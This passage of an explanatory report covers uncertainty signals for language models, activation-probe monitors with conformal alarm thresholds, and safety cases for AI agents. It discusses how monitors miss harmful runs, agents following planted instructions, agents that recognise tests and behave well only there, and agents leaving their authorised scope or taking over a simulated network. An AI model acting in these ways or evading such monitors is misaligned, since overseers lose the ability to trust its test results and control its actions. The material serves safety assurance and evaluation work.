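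## Uncertainty signals from the model itself, and monitors with error guarantees

No test or training method removes every failure, so a deployed system also needs a way to identify individual answers and actions that are likely to be wrong. Reducing the evaluator's uncertainty about the model does not solve this problem, because even a precise estimate of the error rate does not show which future answers will be wrong. If the system has a signal of how doubtful each answer is, it can decline to answer, ask the user for help or send the case to a person.

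### Four signals of doubt

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A long answer has a low probability just because it contains more tokens, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead. Wording also interferes. A model may have no doubt that the answer is Paris but divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The city is Paris". One remedy is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False":

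confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but the percentage is itself generated text and need not match how often the model is right.

Sampling the same question several times provides a third signal, the share of samples that agree. The fourth, semantic entropy, measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect made-up answers. A program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which count as one meaning. If a share pᵢ of the samples falls into group i, the entropy is

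H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Suppose ten answers fall into meaning groups of 7, 2 and 1. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to log 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. If every answer were worded differently, an entropy calculated from the exact text would be 2.30 even if they all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy also depends on how the less common answers are divided, which simple agreement does not measure. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give 0.94, although the most common answer still has 70% of the samples.

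Both measures fail when a model is consistently wrong. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times. The entropy is then 0 and the agreement 100%, the same as when it gives the correct answer every time. More samples would not help, because the method detects inconsistency rather than error. Liang and colleagues describe a maths question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, although its internal activity was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

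### How to score a signal

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It reports 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 50, of which 20 are right. Researchers would usually score these confidence figures in one of four ways:

- Calibration error compares the average confidence in each group of answers with the share that are correct, and averages the gaps. Here the gaps are 10 and 20 points, which gives 0.15.
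- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- The error rate among answered questions shows what happens if the system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Researchers report it together with the share of questions answered.

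The table compares the model's confidence figures with two alternatives. One uses 60% for every answer, and the other changes the model's 90% to 80% and its 60% to 40%.

| Measure | Model's figures | Always 60% | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Error rate when answering half the questions | 20% | 40% | 20% |

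If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) raise this objection to the field's reliance on calibration error in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. An evaluator with enough graded answers can fix poor calibration by relabelling the confidence scores to match observed accuracy, but this won't fix a poor ranking because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

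Calibration still matters when the system has to weigh costs. If a wrong action costs £1,000 and a review costs £50, a review that always catches the error is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. The system can apply this rule only if the actions it gives a 5% chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time.

A model can also be well calibrated on a whole test but badly calibrated on parts of it. Suppose a test has equal numbers of history and chemistry questions, and the model gets 80% of the history questions and 40% of the chemistry questions right. A constant confidence of 60% is then perfectly calibrated overall, but 20 points too low for history and 20 points too high for chemistry. A client whose users ask only about chemistry would be seriously misled about how often the model is right.

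### Which signals hold up across tasks

In the largest recent comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods of estimating uncertainty with five language models on general-knowledge questions, school maths and programming. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, both assess agreement between samples by comparing every pair of sampled answers. Deg measures how dissimilar the answers are on average, and EigV roughly counts the distinct meanings among them, allowing for partial overlap. The ranking of the methods varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before it answered. Larger models also produced lower uncertainty estimates, so a threshold that suits one model may let too many errors through on another.

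Matta and colleagues tested 1,500 difficult factual questions, with 16 samples of each, and found that sample agreement was a much better signal than stated confidence or the "True" or "False" method. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.60. Its calibration error, measured by averaging the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25, compared with 0.78 and 0.70. The other two signals were close to 100% for nearly every answer, right or wrong.

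They also checked whether the confidence figures obey the rules of probability. Some questions had two steps, and confidence in the second step, given the answer to the first, should be at least as high as confidence in the whole question. Sample agreement was higher for the whole question in 31% of cases. Sampling noise probably explains part of this. If the true agreement were 75% on both versions, 16 samples of each would put the whole question ahead about 42% of the time. Stated confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, but mainly because it was almost always near 100%, and a signal that barely varies will pass most consistency tests. The detailed results come from a single model, so the gaps may differ in size for other models.

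Results from Ilia and Aziz are a reason to be cautious about generally preferring signals based on agreement between samples. They compared seven signals on four small models, with people judging which answers were correct. On one set of 100 trivia questions, a measure of how rarely the other samples contradicted an answer was the best signal for both Qwen models and the worst for both Llama models. With 100 questions, an AUROC can easily be off by 5 points, so some of the ranking is noise, but no signal was clearly the best for every model. Grader errors can also distort the comparison, and they tend to lower the scores of the best signals most. When poor automatic graders replaced the people, the top signal for the larger Qwen model fell to about sixth of the seven.

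Suppose, for example, that half the answers are correct and a grader mislabels 10% of them at random. A perfect signal's AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.9, while a useless signal's would stay at 0.5. Real grading errors are seldom random, so they can also change how the signals rank.

Many systems express doubt in words such as "I think" or "probably" instead of percentages. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether each model uses such phrases consistently, even if differently from people. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they measured the average sample agreement of sentences containing each phrase, then checked how well this average predicted the agreement of other sentences with the same phrase. Within a dataset, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across datasets, the error was larger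 for every model, at 0.12 to 0.29.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because the ranking included sentences without any hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan measured internal confidence by sample agreement, so a consistently wrong model would count as confident in their study too.

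### Reading the model's activations

Activation probes, such as the one Heidari and colleagues used to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, use a model's internal activations to predict something about its input or upcoming output. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and more recently as safety monitors. For example, Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations from a prompt to predict, before the model answered, whether it would fail to refuse a malicious request.

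Probes need little extra compute because the model has already calculated the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognize exchanges that could lead to serious harm. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data from other sources. McKenzie and colleagues report that the probes performed comparably to a medium-sized language model used as a monitor, with about a millionth of the compute. They recommend using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

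Using a probe as an alarm requires choosing a threshold. AUROC doesn't help with that choice because it averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms to be usable.

### Deriving a threshold with conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from examples that nobody used to train the monitor. Suppose the security company collects the monitor's scores on n benign runs, where a higher score is more suspicious. If a new benign run resembles those runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks in the combined list. The company sets the threshold at the kth smallest of the n calibration scores, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new score is above it. An alarm therefore requires a rank of k + 1 or higher, and n + 1 − k of the ranks meet that condition:

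P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1)

Ties can only lower the chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance at or below α, the company sets k to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 benign runs and α = 5%, k is 950. Only ranks 951 to 1,000 trigger an alarm, so the chance is at most 50/1,000, or 5%.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is, so it works for any signal. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) applies conformal calibration to scores computed from sampled answers. Semantic entropy and sample agreement are natural candidates for these scores.

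The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With any one set of 999 runs, the monitor's long-run false-alarm rate would usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. If a client wanted 95% confidence that the actual rate is below 5%, the company would have to use the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th, and the monitor would catch slightly fewer harmful runs.

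This stricter guarantee also needs more data. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% on average takes only 19 benign runs, with the threshold set at the highest score. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5% takes at least 59, because the chance that all n calibration scores lie below the top 5% of benign scores is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, so no threshold could meet the requirement. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and its lack of false alarms is not evidence that it works.

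The company must also count false alarms in the unit its reviewers handle, such as a complete run. If the monitor checks an agent at 20 points in a run, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, it will flag 64% of benign runs. The company can correct this by calibrating the monitor on the highest score from each complete run.

### What the threshold leaves open

The calculation uses no harmful examples, so it does not limit how many harmful runs the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned every run a random score would satisfy the 5% limit and miss 95% of the harmful runs. The company could limit the misses by calibrating a second threshold on harmful examples, but those examples would have to resemble future harmful runs. They are hard to collect, and attackers can change their methods.

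Gao's results show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many of the inputs it is meant to catch. A monitor that combined a probe with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.96 at recognizing high-stakes inputs, but it caught only 64% of them at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. Detection was this low partly because Gao had only 69 calibration examples and had to set the threshold at the highest calibration score. As a result, the actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%. At the threshold intended to give 10%, the monitor caught 74% with 2.3% false alarms, so more calibration data would probably have improved detection.

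In a second test, Gao monitored an agent just after it read text containing planted instructions and tried to predict whether it would follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

Even a monitor that detects harmful runs well can give reviewers mostly false alarms, as with the autograder that looked for rare violations. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 64% of harmful runs but also flags 5% of harmless ones, only about 1.3% of its alarms will be correct.

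The limit on false alarms depends on new benign runs resembling the calibration set. In the same test with planted instructions, thresholds that Gao had set for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. At the lowest rate, the probe flagged a safe attempt in 14 of 75 cases. Gao puts the chance of 14 or more at about 0.2% if the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, which is a much smaller change than many agents will face in deployment.

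A limit on the average false alarm rate still allows higher rates in particular groups of tasks. At the 5% threshold, a text-based monitor in this test raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but a company whose agent works mainly in Slack should calibrate the monitor on Slack tasks.

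In two of Gao's four tests, adding the probe clearly improved detection over text features alone, and Gao does not claim that activation monitors generally fail. The two agent tests used one fairly small model, and the test with planted instructions had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the minimum Gao had set. The practical lesson for an assurance team is to ask for the false-alarm and detection rates at the threshold the monitor will use, measured on tasks that are new to it.

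### The King's College London project

A King's College London project aims to build activation probes with guarantees that hold even for inputs designed to fool them. The university's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) announced £300,000 from Open Philanthropy for work by Nicola Paoletti and Osvaldo Simeone on "Verifiably Robust Conformal Probes". An ordinary probe gives a single score for, say, how deceptive a model is being. The planned probes would give a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, and a wide range would show that the score is uncertain. The team plans to test the probes on deception, unethical behaviour, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and "sleeper agents", which are models that misbehave only after a particular trigger.

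The project needs experience with both probabilistic modelling and language models, and King's College London (2026) sought a researcher with experience in areas such as conformal inference and the internal workings of language models. Probability theory supplies the range and the conditions under which it holds, but it can't determine what a "true deception score" is. Somebody has to label examples of deception, and a range that reliably contains a badly chosen label is of little use. To make the range robust, the mathematics can widen it to allow for a specified set of changes to the input, but judging whether that set covers what attackers do takes experience with language models. An attacker who rewrites a prompt may change the activations far more than a bound on small disturbances allows.

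Paoletti and Simeone have since published a related method with other researchers. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, combine a cheap probe with a more expensive language model, the expert. Earlier systems called the expert when the probe was most uncertain, but the expert may be wrong on the same cases. In one example, the probe correctly rated a medical note as low-stakes, and the expert would have replaced this with a confident wrong answer. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict how much the expert would improve the result:

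value of a call = P_expert(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

The system calls the expert when the predicted value is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers test candidates in a fixed order on calibration data. They approve a candidate if the test rejects the hypothesis that the system's error rate is above the target, and they stop at the first candidate that fails. This keeps the chance of approving any bad threshold below a set limit. Among the approved candidates, they choose the one that needs the fewest expert calls.

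The main test of this guarantee set a target of at least 80% accuracy, with at most a 10% chance of missing it. With about 555 calibration cases, a threshold passes only if the system makes 98 errors or fewer (17.7%), while a naive method would accept an error rate of up to 20%. Over 500 random splits of the data, the new method missed the target in 5.6% of trials and the naive one in 43.6%. However, the new method found no acceptable threshold in 34% of trials, and when it did find one, it called the expert on 45% of inputs, compared with 21% for the naive method.

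The splits were random, so these results show that the statistical part works when new data resemble the calibration data. The guarantee covers either accuracy or the number of expert calls. It does not cover inputs designed to evade the probe, and handling those was the harder half of the project's aim.

Accuracy is also a weak target for a safety monitor. The test data contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so a system with no false alarms could reach 80% accuracy while missing 40% of the high-stakes cases. If only 1 case in 1,000 were high-stakes, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. A company adopting the method would do better to target a limit on the share of high-stakes cases missed, and would need enough labelled examples of those cases to test whether the monitor stays within it.

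## From test results to a claim that a system is safe enough

Even with an estimated out-of-scope rate for the agent and a monitor with a known error rate, the security company's client needs to know whether the agent is safe enough to use on its network. A safety case answers this question in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

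### A tree of claims

A safety case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top. An argument breaks this claim down into narrower ones, and the branches end in evidence such as test results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a main claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument divides this into the claims that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, even if it had no safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

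This is an "inability" argument, because it relies on the model being unable to do the harm. A "control" argument relies on restrictions to prevent harm the model could otherwise do, and a "trustworthiness" argument relies on the model not misusing its abilities. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in every completed run, so the developer of a similar model would struggle to argue inability and would need one of the other two arguments.

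For the security agent, part of the tree might look like this:

- Claim: the agent is safe enough to test this client's network.
  - Claim: it will leave its scope in fewer than one run in ten.
    - Evidence: the out-of-scope rate in testing, with its interval.
  - Claim: if it does leave its scope, the damage will be small.
    - Evidence: the limits on its permissions, and the monitor's detection rate.

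The test estimate supports only one branch. Even there, the rate in testing predicts the rate on the client's network only under four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The client's tasks resemble the test tasks | Staff give the agent jobs that the test never included | Compare a sample of real requests with the test items |
| The client gets the same model and safeguards | The provider updates the model, or someone adds a tool | Fix the version, and repeat the test after any change |
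| Elicitation was adequate | Attackers find prompts that send the agent out of scope far more often | Have a separate team search for such prompts |
| The agent behaves the same in tests as in real use | The agent recognizes the test | Vary the realism of the items, and supervise the first real runs |

The confidence interval around the test rate covers none of these four doubts.

### How doubt combines

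Suppose the company is 90% confident in each of the four assumptions, and the argument needs all of them. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The chance that all four assumptions hold is at least 60%, even if they aren't independent. Each has a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 4 × 10% = 40%, and it reaches 40% only if no two ever fail together. If all four always fail together, the chance that they all hold is 90%, which is the maximum. The company can therefore say that its confidence in this part of the argument is between 60% and 90% without knowing how the assumptions are related.

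The 66% is confidence in the argument. The agent may be safe even if the argument fails, for example if the client's tasks differ from the test tasks but contain fewer temptations to leave the scope. A report should therefore not present the 66% as the probability that the agent is safe.

Barrett and colleagues did a similar calculation for a fragment of their cyber example with seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. The two methods give nearly the same result because doubts this small rarely overlap. They expect this level of confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

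They point out that separate arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, an error in that assumption could defeat both, and the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 10%.

Deciding where the 90% figures should come from is harder. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a sunny day might prove right 19 times out of 20. A forecaster can check this against years of past forecasts, but developers have few past safety cases to check against. So the researchers tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives probability estimates, with language models in place of the experts. They say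 this makes the estimates easier to reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, though, just as a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is difficult to quantify but that trying to quantify it can improve a safety case. They prioritise doubts by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want people outside the company to look for doubts, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

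### When doubt outweighs a low failure rate

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked what an expert's confidence in a failure rate implies about the chance of failure on the next use. For example, if an expert says only that they are 90% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, what is the highest overall failure probability consistent with that?

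In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at certain failure. The overall probability of failure is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1001

or about 10%. In general, with a doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the limit is

x + y − xy

Nearly all of the 10% comes from the expert's doubt, so a stronger claim at the same confidence would hardly change it. Even 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in a billion allows an overall failure probability of 10%. To guarantee an overall probability below 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

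A system that always fails would not survive even one test, so clean tests quickly rule out the worst cases. Bishop and colleagues' formula for a system that has passed n tests gives these limits for an expert who began with 90% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000:

| Clean test runs | Highest overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.38% |
| 100 | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% |
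| 10,000 | 0.0104% |

The limit never drops below the original 0.01%, because the expert did not say how likely lower rates are. More importantly, like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the test cases are representative and that the grader catches every failure. If the 10% doubt is about those assumptions, more tests may not reduce it.

Suppose the expert's doubt is that the agent recognizes tests and behaves well only in them. Such an agent would pass 10,000 runs every time. An agent that really fails once in 10,000 runs would have only a 37% chance of passing them all. By Bayes' rule, the doubt after 10,000 clean runs is

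0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23

The clean record has raised the doubt from 10% to 23%. If the honest agent never fails, the doubt stays at 10%, so the tests don't reduce it in either case. Reducing it would take another kind of evidence, such as supervised runs on real work that the agent has no reason to think is a test.

Bishop and colleagues also considered an expert who thinks the system might have no faults. If the expert is 90% confident that the failure rate is below 5 in 10,000, the limit after 1,000 clean tests is 5.4 in 10,000. If the expert also sees a 50% chance that the system is faultless, the limit falls to 1.9 in 10,000. A simple system with a formally verified design could justify such a belief. That belief is hard to justify for a language model that samples its output, because sampling normally leaves some probability on unwanted tokens. A stronger case for a zero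 failure rate would need something outside the model, such as a firewall, that blocks the unwanted action.

### Deciding near a threshold

When an estimate is close to the limit, the decision can depend on the rule. Suppose the security agent leaves its scope in 6 of 100 independent runs, and the limit is 10%. Each run saves the company £50 in labour, and an out-of-scope action costs £2,000 on average. The company could also have an employee approve the agent's actions, which would cost £35 a run and prevent 95% of violations.

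With a uniform prior, the expected violation rate is 7/102, or 6.9%. Violations would therefore cost about £137 a run without approval and £7 with it.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the point estimate | 6% is below 10% | Deploy |
| Act on the 95% upper bound | 11.5% is above 10% | Do not deploy yet |
| Minimize expected loss | Without approval, £50 − £137 = −£87 a run; with approval, £50 − £35 − £7 = £8 | Deploy with approval |

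Acting on the point estimate ignores the amount of data, since 6 violations in 100 runs and 600 in 10,000 lead to the same decision. The upper bound accounts for it. If another 100 runs also produced six violations, the bound would fall to 9.5% and the company could deploy. In Bayesian terms, the upper-bound rule approves the agent if the probability that its rate exceeds the limit is below 5%. That minimizes expected loss if approving an agent above the limit is 19 times as bad as rejecting one below it, but few organizations that use a 95% bound have worked out whether their own losses have roughly that ratio.

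Expected loss takes the costs into account directly. With these costs, the agent breaks even without approval at a violation rate of £50/£2,000, or 2.5%, so the 10% limit was far too lenient. If a violation cost only £500, the break-even rate would be 10%. The agent would then earn about £16 a run without approval and £13 with it, so the company should deploy it without approval, even though the upper bound is above the 10% limit.

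Doubt about the assumptions can reverse that decision. Suppose there is a 66% chance that all four hold, and the violation rate would be 30% if any of them failed. The expected rate becomes 0.66 × 6.9% + 0.34 × 30%, or about 15%. Even at £500 per violation, the agent would lose £24 a run without approval but still earn £11 with it. This doubt matters more here than the uncertainty from having only 100 runs.

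This method is less reliable when a violation could cause a disaster. An average cost of £2,000 might include a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £1 million loss, and nobody can estimate that chance from six violations. A company that could not survive such a loss should also limit what the agent can do.

### From test scores to harm

For a risk to the public, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks, the costs have to come from a quantitative risk model that links test scores to harm. A very simple one is

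extra harm per year = attempted attacks × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × average loss

An evaluation can help estimate how often criminals would succeed with the model, after adjusting for differences between simulated and real networks. The number of attempts, the success rate without the model and the cost of each success have to come from crime data, interviews or expert judgement. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, the model raises their success rate from 2% to 6%, and each success costs £500,000, then the extra harm is £20 million a year.

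Each figure is uncertain. Say the 95% range extends a factor of 5 either way for the number of attempts, 2 for the increase in the success rate and 3 for the average loss. If these errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the combined factor is

exp(√((log 5)² + (log 2)² + (log 3)²)) ≈ 7.9

The range for the extra harm is therefore about £2.5 million to £160 million. Measuring the increase in success rate perfectly would only narrow the factor to 7.0. The developer would learn more by studying how many criminals would use the language model than by running more tests, but this is easy to miss without writing down the probabilistic model.

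Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, identifies several problems that a formula like this leaves out. Several models together might cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone, and a model might contribute to one through a long chain of causes. She recommends measurement models, which state how an unobservable quantity such as risk relates to data that researchers can collect. Others can then check these models for validity and reliability.

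Developers have legal reasons to work on this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the catastrophic risks defined in California's frontier AI law and the systemic risks defined in the EU AI Act.

Barrett and colleagues suggest putting the uncertainty into the claim. A developer could claim that the probability of harm above a certain amount is at most a certain percentage, rather than that a model poses no cyber risk. The weaker claim is easier to support, and readers can decide whether they accept the risk. However, it needs a risk model like the one above, whose inputs are uncertain.

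### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, and the model can do damage during training because it acts through tools, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says unpredictable new behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

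The documents would cover three protections: containment, live monitoring, and training that discourages misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognize tests, set levels of recognition that would block further progress, and store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

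*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how a training run is reviewed. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and a plan is in place to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate that argument.

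These rules work well for some doubts that are hard to quantify. A dissenting report can reveal an assumption the training team never thought to list, and a new security flaw can halt a run without anyone having to estimate its effect on the overall probability. But the people with a veto work for the company that wants to finish the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure the proposal would be enough, but he considered it far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

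In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of research or deployment. The company relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. If each layer failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. If the same cause could defeat all four, they could fail together as often as 10% of the time. A very capable agent might be such a cause, so a safety case for layered protection needs evidence about whether the layers fail together, as well as a failure rate for each.

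According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based mainly on perplexity.

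### What testing can't establish

Safety engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Bishop and colleagues give the example of flight-critical aircraft systems, which are required to fail at most once in a billion hours. They cite two 1993 papers to support the view that nobody will ever be able to claim such rates convincingly with high confidence: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

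By the rule of three, 95% confidence in a rate below one in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the chance that a system with t failure-free hours behind it will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. A much stronger conclusion has to come from the prior, and therefore from evidence other than the test.

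Evaluators can run many copies of an AI agent at once, so they can do more tests than aircraft engineers can. To claim fewer than one disaster in a million runs, they would need about 3 million runs without a disaster, which would cost £15 million at £5 each. They would have to start again with each new model version, and OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month or so after GPT-6 Astra. Even with that many runs, the claim would still depend on the same four assumptions.

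### Guarantees from formal models

One response is to prove that a system is safe instead of testing it. A formal model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave, and a specification defines acceptable behaviour. A proof then shows that the system meets the specification, provided the model is right. The specification can limit a probability, such as the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

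The UK government research agency ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under such guarantees. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that can verify its safety. The programme has changed considerably since. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a stage that would have developed specialized machine learning because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

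In May 2026, his successor, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* that moved the £18 million set aside for that stage into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has a total budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. By December 2026, ARIA was also inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions. A separate team would then attack the software.

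Proofs avoid the 1993 limits because they cover every case in the formal model, including those too rare to appear in any test. But, as Ammann acknowledges, a proof is only as trustworthy as its specifications and assumptions. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, if a proof puts the failure probability below one in a billion but there is a 10% doubt that the formal model matches reality, the overall failure probability could still be 10%.

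There can be much less doubt about a simple component. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A verified firewall could restrict the security agent to the machines on the client's list, regardless of how the language model behaved. The firewall would not stop the agent from damaging one of those machines or misreporting its work, and nobody has a complete formal specification of honest reporting.

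### Structured judgement with tests

Others rely on expert judgement, constrained by explicit claims and supported by tests. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, developers must state exactly what they are claiming. OpenAI's proposal for training runs also mainly takes this approach.

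The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency is a good example of how a system can be accepted as safe enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, it was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. Regulators accepted the software at that level because of the quality of its development and extensive analysis of the code. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

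Testing can support that figure, because 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in it if the test is sound. The regulators reached it by changing what they needed to prove about the software. A company can do the same with an AI agent by limiting its permissions, keeping backups or requiring approval for dangerous steps, so that a modest failure rate becomes tolerable. Structured judgement helps much less where a single failure would be catastrophic and no independent protection exists. The 1993 limits then apply in full, and experts who feel confident in a rate of one in a billion cannot practically check whether they are right.

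### The objection of false precision

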